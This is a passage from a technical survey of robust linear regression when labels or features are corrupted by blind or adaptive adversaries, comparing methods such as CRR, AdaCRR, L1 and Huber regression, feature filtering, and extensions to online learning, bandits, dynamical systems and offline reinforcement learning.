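The totals are approximate because they omit one effect. With 100 features, the adversary can also search for a direction in which the sample happens to be vulnerable, which adds a term of order $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha p/n}$. At 10,000 points this term is about 0.01 for $\alpha = 0.01$ and 0.02 for $\alpha = 0.05$.

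At 1 percent corruption, sampling error is the larger part of the total error until there are about 21,000 points. At 5 percent, corruption is the larger part from about 1,100 points onward, so more data helps little once there are 10,000 points. Collecting ten times as many would reduce the total error from 0.42 to 0.35, while checking labels until only 100 of the 500 false ones remain would reduce it to 0.18.

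Sample sizes calculated from the rates alone are around 40 times too large. Setting $\sqrt{p/n}$ equal to $\alpha$ gives $n = p/\alpha^2$, which is a million points at 1 percent corruption and 40,000 at 5 percent. Chinot's rule that up to about $\sqrt{pn}$ false labels do not change the rate also gives too high a number. Here $\sqrt{pn}$ is 1,000 labels, but about 150 are enough for the corruption error to equal the sampling error.

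Adding less reliable data can increase the error. When data points have different known corruption rates, the estimator of Chaudhuri and colleagues uses only the $N(t)$ points with rates up to a chosen threshold $t$. Its squared error is of order $p/N(t) + t^2$ when $\sigma = 1$. Suppose a learner has 100,000 points with a corruption rate of 1 percent and could add a million with a rate of 5 percent. With $p = 100$ features, the expression is 0.0011 for the first batch alone and 0.0026 for both together, so this estimator should leave out the larger batch.

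## When the adversary has not seen the data

Several methods are consistent against an oblivious (or blind) adversary even if it corrupts nearly all the labels, whereas the limit for an adaptive adversary is one half.

### Why blind errors cancel

In L1 regression, label $i$ pulls on the slope with strength $|x_i|$, however large its residual. Suppose 500 of 10,000 labels are false and there is one standard normal feature. An adaptive adversary corrupts the 500 points with the largest $|x_i|$ and makes them all pull the same way, for a total pull of about 1,170. A blind adversary can choose the sign of $b_i$, but the pull has the sign of $b_i x_i$, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. The 500 pulls therefore mostly cancel, leaving a net pull of about $\sqrt{500} \approx 22$.

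The error of the fit follows from the same balance of pulls as before. At the true slope, all $n$ labels pull in random directions, so the net pull is about $\sqrt n$. If the slope is off by a small amount $u$, the $(1-\alpha)n$ correct labels pull it back with total strength $(1-\alpha)n\sqrt{2/\pi}\,u/\sigma$. The two are equal when

$$u \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{(1-\alpha)\sqrt n} \approx \frac{1.25\,\sigma}{(1-\alpha)\sqrt n}.$$

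| False labels | Typical error, 10,000 points | Typical error, 1,000,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.013σ | 0.0013σ |
| 50% | 0.025σ | 0.0025σ |
| 90% | 0.13σ | 0.013σ |
| 99% | no useful estimate | 0.13σ |

With $p$ uncorrelated features, the error is about $\sqrt p$ times as large. The formula does not include the size of the corruptions, because size does not affect the pulls. Blind errors also cancel in least squares, but the remainder is proportional to their size. If half of 10,000 labels are off by $1{,}000\sigma$, the least-squares slope is typically off by $7\sigma$.

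The cancellation only works for features that vary in sign, so it does not protect an intercept, which is the coefficient of a feature that always equals 1. If a blind adversary adds a huge positive error to 5 percent of the labels, the median of the labels rises by $0.066\sigma$ at any sample size. D'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, use a constant feature to show that no method can avoid such an error if the label errors are slightly biased in one direction. *Robust Linear Regression for General Feature Distribution* (2022) concludes that accurate prediction requires either features centered on zero or a covariance matrix with no zero eigenvalue.

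A learner who needs only the slopes can cancel the intercept by subtracting data points in pairs, as Sasai and Fujisawa do. But if half the labels are false, only a quarter of the pairs have two correct labels.

### CRR: correcting labels instead of discarding them

The first efficient thresholding method with a proof of consistency was CRR, which Bhatia, Jain and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Consistent Robust Regression*. Unlike TORRENT, CRR keeps every point and tries to repair the labels. It starts with all corruption estimates at zero and repeats three steps:

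1. Subtract the estimated corruptions from the labels and fit least squares to all $n$ points.
2. Compute the residuals of the original labels under this fit.
3. Take the $k$ largest residuals as the new corruption estimates and set the other estimates to zero.

CRR fits the same features in every round, so it can reuse most of the computation. With 1,000 features, it ran up to 5 times as fast as TORRENT and up to 20 times as fast as a Lasso that also estimates the corruptions.

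The proof has two phases. The first uses the subset conditions on the features to bring the error down to a small multiple of $\sigma$, and it doesn't rely on the adversary not having seen the data. The second fixes one possible error of the current fit and treats the corruptions as independent of the features, so that they average out. It then uses a fine grid to extend the result to all small errors. Each round shrinks the error to at most 0.91 of its previous size, plus a term of order $\sigma\sqrt{p/n}$ up to logarithmic factors, so the final error is of that order.

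This theorem requires $k$ to be at least twice the number of false labels and at most $n/10{,}000$, so the proven tolerance is one false label in 20,000, or 0.005 percent. Later papers disagree on the limit, and Suggala and colleagues put it at 1 percent. Bhatia and colleagues chose a simple proof over good constants, and their experiments included data with 37 percent false labels.

In those experiments, the false labels were at random positions and had errors between 10 and 20. CRR was about as accurate as TORRENT, which has no such consistency theorem. This is expected because the two methods can stop at the same fits. When CRR stops changing, each repaired label lies exactly on the fitted line and does not shift it, so the fit is the same as if CRR had discarded those $k$ points.

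### Why a fixed cutoff gets stuck

Thresholding can leave false labels that depend on the features, even when the false labels as a whole are unrelated to them. The cutoff removes the false labels far from the current fit and keeps those near it, and whether a label is near the fit depends on its features.

Suggala and colleagues give an example with one standard normal feature, a true slope of 0 and no dense noise. A random 80 percent of the labels equal 1 and the rest equal 0. TORRENT keeps the 20 percent of points with the smallest residuals. When the fitted slope is 0.79, these are the correct labels with $|x|$ below 0.45 and the false labels with $x$ between 0.82 and 1.71, where the fitted line is close to 1. Nearly two thirds of the kept points are false, and least squares on them returns 0.79 again.

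This failure is weaker than those caused by adaptive attacks on TORRENT, because it requires a bad starting point. In a large sample, least squares on all the points gives a slope near 0, and starting from that slope, TORRENT discards exactly the false labels. Still, the example shows that if a method always discards a fixed number of points, a guarantee for nearly total corruption cannot hold from every starting point.

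A short calculation shows what makes a cutoff safe. Let $\tau$ be the cutoff, $q(\tau)$ the fraction of labels whose total error $|\varepsilon_i + b_i|$ is below it, and $g(\tau)$ the density of these errors at $\tau$. Suppose the current slope is too high by a small amount $u$. A label whose error is just above $\tau$ now survives if $x_i$ is positive, and one whose error is just below $\tau$ drops out if $x_i$ is negative. The survivors near the cutoff therefore pull the slope further up, and the error after the next fit is about

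$$u' \approx \frac{\tau\,g(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\,u.$$

The error shrinks only if this factor is below 1. When many labels have errors close to the cutoff, $g(\tau)$ is large and a small error can grow.

### AdaCRR: a cutoff where few points lie

AdaCRR, the method of Suggala and colleagues, looks for a cutoff with few residuals nearby. It splits the data at random into batches, fits least squares to the first, and then processes one new batch of $m$ points per round:

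1. Compute the absolute residuals on the new batch and divide their range into intervals of equal width $I$. The width is large enough for the first interval to contain every correct label, and it shrinks from round to round as the fit improves.
2. Find the first interval, counting from zero, that contains fewer than $\gamma m/(j\log m)$ points, where $j$ is its position and $\gamma$ is a setting.
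3. Keep all points in the earlier intervals and discard all points in the later ones.
4. For each point inside the chosen interval, draw a separate random cutoff within $I/18$ of the interval's midpoint, and keep the point if its residual is below it.
5. Fit least squares to the kept points.

Such an interval always exists among roughly the first $m^{1/\gamma}$ intervals. If the first $J$ intervals all had too many points, together they would contain at least $\gamma m(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1J)/\log m$ points, which exceeds $m$ once $J$ reaches $m^{1/\gamma}$.

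If the points in the chosen interval are spread evenly, the density there is below $\gamma/(jI\log m)$. The cutoff is about $jI$, so the product $\tau g(\tau)$ is below $\gamma/\log m$. Since at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the points survive, the error shrinks in each round by a factor of order

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\alpha)\log m}.$$

With separate random cutoffs, a small change in the fit moves only a few points in or out, even when the points are not spread evenly. If all points shared one cutoff, an adversary who knows the algorithm could give thousands of labels the same error, right at the cutoff, and a tiny change in the fit would then move many of them together.

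AdaCRR does not try to remove every false label. Those with moderate errors stay in the fit, where their effects average out because the adversary chose them blindly. Keeping them adds a factor $m^{1/\gamma}$ to the error bound. A larger $\gamma$ reduces this factor but also lowers the tolerable corruption. With $\gamma = 2\log m/\log\log m$, the factor is only $\sqrt{\log m}$, and the final error is at most of order

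$$\frac{\sigma}{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{p\log^2 n + \log^3 n}{n}}, \qquad \text{for}\quad \alpha \le 1 - \frac{\Theta(1)}{\log\log n},$$

up to further logarithmic factors. Here $\Theta(1)$ stands for an unspecified constant.

The tolerance approaches 1 very slowly. If the constant were 1, AdaCRR would tolerate 62 percent false labels with a million points and 82 percent with $10^{100}$. Holding $\gamma$ constant improves the tolerance to $1 - \Theta(1)/\log n$ but gives the error bound a larger factor, which is 10 for $\gamma = 4$ and batches of 10,000 points. AdaCRR also needs an upper bound on $\sigma$, and Suggala and colleagues do not know whether one can be obtained from the data alone.

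In the AdaCRR experiments with more than half the labels false and $\sigma = 1$, a quarter of all the labels were off by 1,000, another quarter by about 32, and the remaining false ones by up to 10. AdaCRR withstood more corruption than TORRENT, CRR and most other methods, but Huber regression was about as accurate. AdaCRR's main advantage over Huber regression was speed, as it ran up to 100 times as fast with 50 and 100 features. In these tests, AdaCRR used intervals much narrower than the theorem requires and a noise estimate of exactly twice the true $\sigma$. Its settings were fixed, while the other methods were carefully tuned.

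### L1 and Huber regression when most labels are false

Earlier evidence that L1 methods tolerate such corruption came from face recognition. *Dense Error Correction via L1-Minimization* (Wright and Ma, 2008) studies a problem in which each pixel of a new photograph is a data point. The pixel's label is its brightness in the new photograph, and its features are its brightness in each stored photograph. The few nonzero coefficients show who the person is. The method minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and corruptions, and it recognized 38 people almost perfectly with up to 60 percent of the pixels randomly corrupted.

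Wright and Ma prove that as the number of pixels grows, the method recovers the coefficients exactly at any fixed corruption level below 100 percent. The result requires nonnegative and very sparse coefficients, stored images that closely resemble one another, and no dense noise. The theorem covers almost all patterns of corruption positions and signs, so an adversary who has seen the features may be able to pick an exception.

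*Exact recoverability from dense corrupted observations via L1 minimization* (Nguyen and Tran, 2011) proves a similar result for features taken from an orthogonal matrix, such as a Fourier transform. The paper states that about 90 percent of the labels can be false if their positions are random. The more general theorem behind this figure multiplies the fraction by an unspecified constant, so the exact percentage is uncertain. With dense noise, the error bound is proportional to the noise and does not vanish with more data.

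Huber regression does achieve consistency. A 2014 analysis by Tsakonas and colleagues already showed this, but it needed a sample size that grows like $p^2$. D'Orsi and colleagues reduce the requirement to a constant times $p/(1-\alpha)^2$, with an error of order

$$\frac{\sigma}{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac pn}.$$

Their proof bounds the error by dividing the net pull at $w^*$ by the resistance to an error, as in the calculation with one feature. The net pull is of order $\sqrt{p/n}$ per point, because each label has a limited pull in a random direction. The resistance is proportional to $1-\alpha$, because only the correct labels provide it. The older analysis could establish this resistance only within a distance of about $1/\sqrt p$ from $w^*$, while the new one establishes it within a constant distance.

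No method can do better in general. A blind adversary can add normal errors with a standard deviation of about $\sigma/(1-\alpha)$ to the labels. Roughly a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the labels are then still within $\sigma$ of the truth, which is all the model requires of correct labels. The problem is then ordinary regression with more noise, for which the best possible error has this order. Consistency is therefore impossible when $1-\alpha$ is below about $\sqrt{p/n}$. But the constants in the theorem are loose. With 100 features and 90 percent false labels, it requires about 22 million points and guarantees an error of $0.22\sigma$, while the calculation for L1 regression gives about $0.03\sigma$.

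| Method | Proven tolerance of blind corruption | Error with dense noise, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| CRR | 0.005% | $\sigma\sqrt{p/n}$ |
| AdaCRR | $1 - \Theta(1)/\log\log n$ | $\frac{\sigma}{1-\alpha}\sqrt{p/n}$ |
| L1 with sparse coefficients (Wright and Ma) | any fraction below 1 | not covered |
| L1 with sparse coefficients (Nguyen and Tran) | a constant fraction, stated as about 90% | proportional to the noise |
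| Huber regression (d'Orsi and colleagues) | $1 - \Theta(1)\sqrt{p/n}$ | $\frac{\sigma}{1-\alpha}\sqrt{p/n}$ |

For uncorrelated normal features, d'Orsi and colleagues also give a simple method that estimates the coefficient of each feature $j$ by the median of the ratios $y_i/x_{ij}$, where $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ at point $i$. The contributions of the other features act as extra noise, so the method subtracts its predictions from the labels and repeats on fresh data to shrink that noise. Its running time is proportional to the size of the data. *Online Robust Regression via SGD on the l1 loss* (2020) updates its estimate by a small step after each point, and the squared error of the averaged estimate falls like $1/n$. For sparse coefficients, *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers* (2021) obtains consistency by adding a penalty to the Huber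 loss.

Without dense noise, far fewer points contain enough information for exact recovery. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, note that about $p/(1-\alpha)$ points are enough, but that all known fast methods need about $p/(1-\alpha)^2$. With 100 features and 1 percent correct labels, the first is 10,000 points and the second is 1,000,000, up to constants.

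They also give evidence that fast methods can't close this gap. In their hard case, the corruptions are normal variables rounded to multiples of a small spacing, so a small fraction are exactly zero. An algorithm that uses only approximate averages of the data can hardly distinguish these corruptions from unrounded normal noise. It therefore needs either a superpolynomial number of averages or averages as accurate as about $\sqrt p/(1-\alpha)^2$ points would give. It is not known whether the $\sqrt p$ in this bound can be raised to $p$.

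A learner can also compute a valid confidence interval for a coefficient without knowing how many labels are corrupted. In *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025) first remove the effect of the other features. They then test each candidate value by summing the labels' upward and downward pulls on the coefficient, after limiting each pull with a smooth function. At the true value, the pulls have random directions, so their sum rarely exceeds a known bound, whatever the corruptions are. The interval contains every value whose sum stays within that bound. With fewer correct labels, a wrong value changes the sum less, so the interval is longer. Its length is proportional to $1/\left((1-\alpha)\sqrt n\right)$. The proof requires $n$ to be much larger than $p^2$.

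### Heavy-tailed noise as blind corruption

These results also cover noise with extreme values in data nobody has tampered with. The noise is independent of the features, so a learner can treat its extreme values as corruptions by a blind adversary. The least-squares error, by contrast, may not shrink as data accumulate, for example under Cauchy noise with one normally distributed feature.

Suggala and colleagues choose a level $\rho$ and treat every label whose noise exceeds $\rho$ in magnitude as corrupted. The error of AdaCRR is then of order $\frac{\rho}{1-\alpha_\rho}\sqrt{p/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\alpha_\rho$ is the fraction of labels treated as corrupted. For Cauchy noise of scale $\sigma$, setting $\rho = \sigma$ makes this fraction one half, so $\rho/(1-\alpha_\rho)$ is $2\sigma$. Setting $\rho = 10\sigma$ lowers the fraction to 6 percent but raises $\rho/(1-\alpha_\rho)$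 to about $10.7\sigma$. Splitting the noise this way makes the remaining noise depend on the corruptions, so the proof needs small changes.

L1 regression also handles Cauchy noise well. For Cauchy noise with scale $\sigma$, the balance-of-pulls argument gives an error of about $1.57\sigma\sqrt{p/n}$, compared with $1.25\sigma\sqrt{p/n}$ for normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. In experiments by Suggala and colleagues with Cauchy noise, the errors of both AdaCRR and Huber regression shrank with more data.

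The same approach can estimate a mean only if the noise is symmetric. Earlier lower bounds show that asymmetric heavy tails make mean estimation harder, for the same reason that an adversary can bias an intercept estimate without seeing the data.

### Which faults are really blind

The theorems in this section assume that the error *added* to each label is independent of the features. Electrical interference that adds a spike to a sensor's reading satisfies this assumption. A misplaced decimal point violates it because it multiplies the label by ten, so the error grows with the true label.

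Even a broken sensor may not cause blind corruption, although Bhatia and colleagues give unresponsive camera pixels as an example. If a dead sensor always reports 0, the error it adds is minus the correct reading, which depends on the features. If this happens to a random 5 percent of the labels in a regression with one normal feature, the L1 slope is too small by about $0.05\sigma$ at any sample size. Without dense noise, L1 regression returns a slope of 0 once more than half the labels are stuck at 0.

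Fraud fits the blind model less well, although both Suggala and colleagues and *Online Robust Regression via SGD on the l1 loss* cite it as an application. People who fake ratings choose which products to promote, so the corruption can depend on the products' properties, which are the features. If they can also see the existing ratings, the adaptive model is the right one.

A guarantee that assumes a blind adversary can be badly misleading when the adversary has seen the features. If AdaCRR uses the interval width from its theorem, with batches of 10,000 points and one standard normal feature, the width never falls below $18\sigma\sqrt{2\log 10{,}000} \approx 77\sigma$. An adversary who sees the features can take the 5 percent of points with the largest $|x|$, add $70\sigma$ to the labels where $x$ is positive, and subtract $70\sigma$ where it is negative. All residuals stay in the first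 interval, so AdaCRR keeps every point, and its slope is wrong by about $8\sigma$. This is about 50 times the error floor for an adaptive adversary at that corruption level. If the same errors fell on points chosen blindly, the slope would be off by about $0.16\sigma$, and by less with larger batches.

Real data may contain both kinds of corruption. Liu and Novikov (2024), in *Robust Sparse Regression with Non-Isotropic Designs*, allow a blind adversary to corrupt most of the labels and an adaptive one to replace a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the data points. They use a weighted Huber loss with a penalty that favors sparse coefficients. No earlier polynomial-time method for sparse regression with fewer than $p^2$ points had an error that shrinks faster than $\sqrt\epsilon$, even with Gaussian noise in place of the blind adversary.

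## When the features are heavy-tailed, arbitrary or corrupted themselves

Fast methods can withstand an adaptive adversary when well-behaved features spread influence over many data points. Many real features are not so well-behaved. Incomes and city sizes have much heavier tails than a normal variable, and in data collected over time, earlier decisions can determine later features. When the data come from untrusted sources, the features may be corrupted as well as the labels.

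### Filtering the features before the fit

Pensia and colleagues deal with extreme features by deleting some data points before they run Huber regression. They use only the features to decide which points to delete. If the noise is independent of the features, the labels of the remaining correct points still follow $w^*$, so the deletion does not bias the fit, as deleting points because of their labels could.

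The filter assumes that clean features have mean zero, variance 1 and no correlations. It repeats three steps:

1. Find the direction $v$ in which the remaining points have the largest average $(x_i \cdot v)^2$.
2. Stop if this average is close to 1, as it would be for clean, well-behaved features.
3. Otherwise, delete some points at random, favouring those with large $(x_i \cdot v)^2$, and return to step 1.

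The points far out along $v$ cause the excess, so the filter is most likely to remove them. It also removes some ordinary points, but provably deletes only a small fraction of the data in total. Every large subset of the remaining points then varies by a similar amount in all directions, as Huber regression requires.

This helps even without an adversary. If the noise has finite variance but heavy tails, the error of least squares can be of order ten times its usual size with probability 1 percent. For filtered Huber regression, 99 percent confidence adds only a term of order $\sigma\sqrt{\log(100)/n}$ to the usual $\sigma\sqrt{p/n}$. With 100 features, that is an increase of about a fifth, up to constants.

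With an adversary, the error depends on how many moments of the features are bounded. A false label pulls on the fit in direction $v$ with strength at most $\gamma|x_i \cdot v|$, where $\gamma$ is the Huber cutoff. For any set $F$ of $\alpha n$ points, Hölder's inequality gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i \in F}|x_i \cdot v| \;\le\; \alpha^{1-1/k}\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n |x_i \cdot v|^k\right)^{1/k}.$$

If the $k$-th moment is bounded, the total pull per data point is therefore at most of order $\gamma\alpha^{1-1/k}$. Pensia and colleagues prove an error of this order for $k \ge 4$, with $\gamma$ a constant multiple of $\sigma$. Their theorem also covers strong contamination, in which the adversary replaces whole data points.

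| Features of the correct points | Error due to corruption, up to constants | Value at $\alpha = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, known covariance | $\sigma\alpha\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$ | 0.02σ |
| Four bounded moments, known covariance | $\sigma\alpha^{3/4}$ | 0.03σ |
| Four bounded moments, unknown covariance with eigenvalues between 1/2 and 2 | $\sigma\sqrt\alpha$ | 0.10σ |

Requiring four bounded moments is weaker than requiring sub-Gaussian tails, but it still excludes some common distributions. Student's $t$ meets the requirement with five degrees of freedom but not with three. The learner also needs a bound on the fourth moment to set the filter.

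The method also needs an upper bound on $\alpha$, because its filter has to be set for the amount of corruption that may be present. A bound that is too high is safe, but the guaranteed error then depends on the bound instead of the true $\alpha$. If the features are heavy-tailed but nobody has tampered with the data, a small constant setting is enough.

The same filter can precede L1 regression or hard thresholding. Hard thresholding then has an error of order $\sigma\alpha^{1/4}$ if the noise has four bounded moments. Pensia and colleagues don't know whether this weaker rate is a limitation of the method or of their proof.

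*Robust Linear Regression* (Bakshi and Prasad, 2020) proves that no method can improve on the rate $\alpha^{1-1/k}$ for features with $k$ bounded moments. Under a somewhat stronger moment condition, the paper's algorithm achieves this rate without knowing the covariance. It uses a sum-of-squares program, and the number of data points it needs grows as a power of $p$ whose exponent increases with $k$.

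No method can succeed if bounded variance is the only assumption on the features. Suppose a feature is zero except on a fraction $\alpha$ of the points, where it equals $1/\sqrt\alpha$ or $-1/\sqrt\alpha$ with equal probability. Its variance is 1, but an adversary that chooses which labels to corrupt can corrupt all those that carry information about the slope. Bakshi and Prasad prove the corresponding impossibility for strong contamination, even when the clean data lie exactly on a line.

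### Arbitrary features and corruption at random times

If the features can be anything, the adversary must not choose which labels to corrupt. In *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020) select the labels open to corruption at random, each with probability $\alpha$ and independently of everything else. The adversary may replace a selected label with any value, using everything it knows about the data. The features have length at most 1, and $w^*$ has length at most $R$.

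With such features, recovering $w^*$ is often impossible even from clean data. If two features have been equal on every data point, the labels reveal only the sum of their coefficients. That sum is enough to predict the labels of these points, however. The goal is therefore a small prediction error on the clean part of the labels:

$$\left(\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \bigl(x_t \cdot (\hat w - w^*)\bigr)^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

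Chen and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that works for any $\alpha$ below one half. Its error is of order $\sigma\alpha\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$, plus terms that vanish as $n$ grows. The slowest of these terms falls like $n^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times as many points. The error that remains for large $n$ does not depend on $R$.

That part can't go to zero in general. If the only feature always equals 1, the problem becomes estimating a mean, and the error floor is of order $\sigma\alpha$. The consistent estimator for randomly placed corruption relies on normal features, which provide points far from zero.

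L1 and Huber regression can do much worse here. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, $\sigma = 1$ and $R = 10{,}000$, and the single feature is $1/10{,}000$ on nearly all points and $-1$ on one point in 200,000. The adversary raises the corrupted labels of the common points arbitrarily far. The common points have about 20 times the total $|x|$ of the rare ones, so the rare labels can cancel only half of the corrupted labels' pull on the slope. In a large sample, the L1 slope is too high by about 700. This shifts the common predictions by only 0.07 but the rare ones by 700, and the root-mean-square error is about 1.6. Chen and colleagues guarantee an error of 0.15, up to a constant.

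They prove that a version of this example defeats every method that minimizes a convex loss. A loss that limits the influence of false labels also limits the influence of rare points with correct labels. Least squares does give an error of 700 a large influence, but it also puts no limit on the influence of false labels.

The method in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* returns to squared errors and controls which points the learner may discard. It alternates between weighted least squares and a new choice of weights, much as TORRENT alternates between refitting and discarding. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and minimize the weighted sum of squared residuals, but in every direction they must preserve almost a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the sum of squares:

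$$\sum_t a_t (x_t \cdot v)^2 \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\sum_t (x_t \cdot v)^2 - \text{a small slack} \qquad\text{for every unit vector } v.$$

This constraint is reasonable when corruption is random, because the correct points are then a random subset and satisfy it with high probability. In the example, the rare points account for 99.8 percent of the sum of squares, so the learner can't discard them all to improve the fit elsewhere. Solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem, gives the best weights in polynomial time.

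The alternation can get stuck once a third of the labels are false. Suppose the false labels all follow a second model, and the current fit is halfway between that model and the true one. Without dense noise, the correct and false labels of points with the same features then have equally large residuals. Keeping all the false labels and a random half of the correct ones is an optimal choice of weights, and least squares on this set returns the same halfway model. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the alternation with a sum-of-squares program when between one third and one half of the labels are false.

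### Predicting one round at a time

In *online* regression, the features arrive one round at a time, and the learner must predict each label before seeing it. The adversary may choose each $x_t$ based on all previous rounds, but it can corrupt only randomly selected labels. Over $T$ rounds, Chen and colleagues bound the total squared prediction error by a constant times $\sigma^2\alpha^2\log(1/\alpha)\,T$, plus terms that grow more slowly than $T$.

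Their learner uses the same coefficients $w$ for a batch of rounds, then makes a robust fit $\tilde w$ to that batch. If $w$ and $\tilde w$ give similar predictions on the batch, $w$ must have predicted well, so the learner keeps it. If they differ, the difference shows on which side of $w$ the good coefficients lie, so the learner rules out the other side and changes $w$. Each change shrinks the region of possible coefficients, which limits the number of changes. The learner never has to find $w^*$, because an error in a coefficient adds no prediction error until that coefficient affects a prediction.

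The same approach works for *contextual bandits*, where the learner chooses among $K$ actions in each round and sees only the loss of the chosen one. An advertiser learns whether a visitor clicked on the ad shown, but not whether they would have clicked on another. Chen and colleagues compare the learner's true losses with those of the best fixed rule for choosing actions. In the long run, the learner's excess loss per round is of order $\sigma\alpha\sqrt{K\log(1/\alpha)}$. With ten actions and 1 percent corruption, this is $0.07\sigma$, up to a constant.

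The repeated semidefinite programs are slow. *Robust and differentially private stochastic linear bandits* (Charisopoulos, Esfandiari and Mirrokni, 2023) uses a simpler filter for bandits with a fixed set of actions. The method chooses a batch of actions that covers the features well, turns each reward into one term of the least-squares formula, and robustly estimates the average of these terms. It tolerates corruption with probability below one quarter. Without the privacy requirement, and for noise of level 1, its long-run excess loss per round is of order $\sqrt{\alpha p}$ when $\alpha p$ is below 1. This rate is weaker than that of the slower method, which scales with $\alpha$ rather than $\sqrt{\alpha}$.

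### Dynamical systems

In a linear dynamical system, the features are the system's own past states. The state at time $t$ is a vector $x_t$ of $m$ numbers, and the next state is $A^*x_t$ plus noise. The learner tries to find the matrix $A^*$ from one run of length $T$. What an adversary can do depends on whether it disturbs the system or falsifies the recorded states.

A disturbance changes the system's actual state, but the learner still sees the true states. An attack at one step therefore acts as a false label for that step, and the next step starts from a correctly recorded state. Kim and Lavaei (2026), in *Huber-based Robust System Identification with Near-Optimal Guarantees Across Independent and Adversarial Regimes*, study Huber regression in this setting. Under ordinary noise, its error falls like $1/\sqrt T$ if small noise values are common enough and either the noise is symmetric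 or the system is linear. Under sparse attacks, the error stays below a constant. The theorem in *System Identification under Noise and Attack Regimes* (2026) requires the run length to grow at least like $m^2$ to guarantee the rate under ordinary noise.

A false record is harder to handle, because it spoils both a label and the next step's features. *RobustLDS*, from October 2026, gives what it describes as the first guarantee for a single run with adversarially corrupted records of this kind. The adversary picks $s$ of the $T$ time points without seeing the data, then falsifies those states in any way it likes. The true matrix has only $k$ nonzero entries, and the system must be strictly stable, so that the effect of a shock dies out. The learner discards pairs of consecutive states with very large entries, then fits the matrix together with a correction for each step, as in the shift form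 of Huber regression. The distance between the estimated and true matrices is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac kT} + \sqrt{\frac{ms}{T}},$$

up to logarithms. For a fixed corrupted fraction $\alpha = s/T$, the second term is $\sqrt{m\alpha}$ and does not shrink with a longer run. The rate is probably close to optimal for estimating the matrix and the corrections together. For the matrix alone, *RobustLDS* suggests that the corruption term should be proportional to $\alpha$ instead of $\sqrt\alpha$, as it is for independent data.

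The theorem also requires $T$ to be larger than $k^2s$ times several other factors, so with the 150 nonzero entries used in the experiments, it applies only when fewer than one state in 22,500 is corrupted. In experiments with 50 state variables and up to 10 percent of the states corrupted at random times, most of the proposed methods still became more accurate as the run grew longer. The experiments gave the learner the true sum of the absolute values of the entries of $A^*$, which the theorem assumes it knows.

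### Learning decisions from old records

Offline reinforcement learning uses records of past decisions to find a better decision rule without collecting new data. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) considers $N$ recorded episodes of $H$ steps each, with a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. An adversary inspects the records and replaces a fraction $\alpha$ of the episodes. There may be more features than episodes, but only $s$ features matter.

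The learner runs a regression for each step, working backward from the last. The features describe the situation and the action taken, and the label is the reward plus the estimated value of what follows. An error in one regression therefore enters the labels of the next.

The guarantees depend on how well the records cover the possible situations:

| What the records cover | Loss due to corruption, compared with the best rule | Computation |
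|---|---|---|
| Every combination of features, with variance at least $\xi$ | $H^3 s\sqrt\alpha/\xi$ | polynomial time |
| What the best rule would encounter, up to a factor $\rho$ | $H^3\sqrt{s\rho\alpha}$ | no fast method known |
| The same, with a fast regression step | $H^3\sqrt{s\rho}\,\alpha^{1/4}$ | another step is still slow |

The remaining slow step limits the number of nonzero coefficients. Dropping this limit would bring back a dependence on the total number of features.

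The standard approach lowers the estimated value of every situation and action by a safety margin. Under the weaker coverage assumption, this fails even without corruption. The learner doesn't know which features matter, so the margin must allow for every possible small set of them and becomes too large to be useful. Tran and colleagues instead evaluate one decision rule at a time and ensure only that they don't overestimate its total value from the starting point.

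These bounds are informative only when there is very little corruption. The total reward is at most $H$, so a loss bound above $H$ gives no information. Ignoring constants, for $H = 10$ and $s = \rho = 1$, the bound $H^3\sqrt{s\rho\alpha}$ falls below $H$ only when fewer than one episode in 10,000 is false.

### One false point far from the rest

Under strong contamination, one data point can make both L1 and Huber regression fail. Suppose there are 1,000 points with a standard normal feature and a true slope of 1, and the adversary replaces one of them with $x = 10{,}000$ and $y = 0$. The other points have a total $|x|$ of about 800, so the false point outweighs them in the weighted median of $y/x$, and L1 regression returns a slope of exactly 0.

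Huber regression limits the residual to $\gamma$ but still multiplies it by $x$. The other 999 points can exert a total pull of at most $800\gamma$. The false point matches that pull with a residual of only $0.08\gamma$, so the fitted slope is at most $0.000008\gamma$. Checking the residuals would not reveal the problem, because the false point fits almost perfectly.

This point raises the average of $x^2$ from 1 to about 100,000, so the filter detects it from the features and removes it before the fit. The adversary then has to place its false points among the genuine ones, where each has a limited effect on the fit.

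Another approach is to run gradient descent with a robust estimate of the gradient. The gradient of the squared error at $w$ is the average of the vectors $(x_i \cdot w - y_i)\,x_i$, and ordinary gradient descent moves $w$ in the opposite direction. The robust version estimates this average with a method that tolerates corrupted vectors.

The algorithm of Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart uses a similar idea. For uncorrelated features with variance 1, it filters the vectors $y_i x_i$ and averages those that remain to estimate $w^*$. The error is proportional to the typical size of the labels, which may be much larger than $\sigma$. The algorithm therefore subtracts its predictions from the labels and repeats the estimate on the residuals until the error is of order $\sigma\alpha\log(1/\alpha)$. Up to logarithmic factors, $p/\alpha^2$ data points are enough.

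### Why the covariance matters so much

These filters work because false points can't move an average far without also increasing the variance. To move the average by $\delta$, a fraction $\alpha$ of the points must lie at an average distance of $\delta/\alpha$ from it, which adds at least

$$\alpha\left(\frac\delta\alpha\right)^2 = \frac{\delta^2}{\alpha}$$

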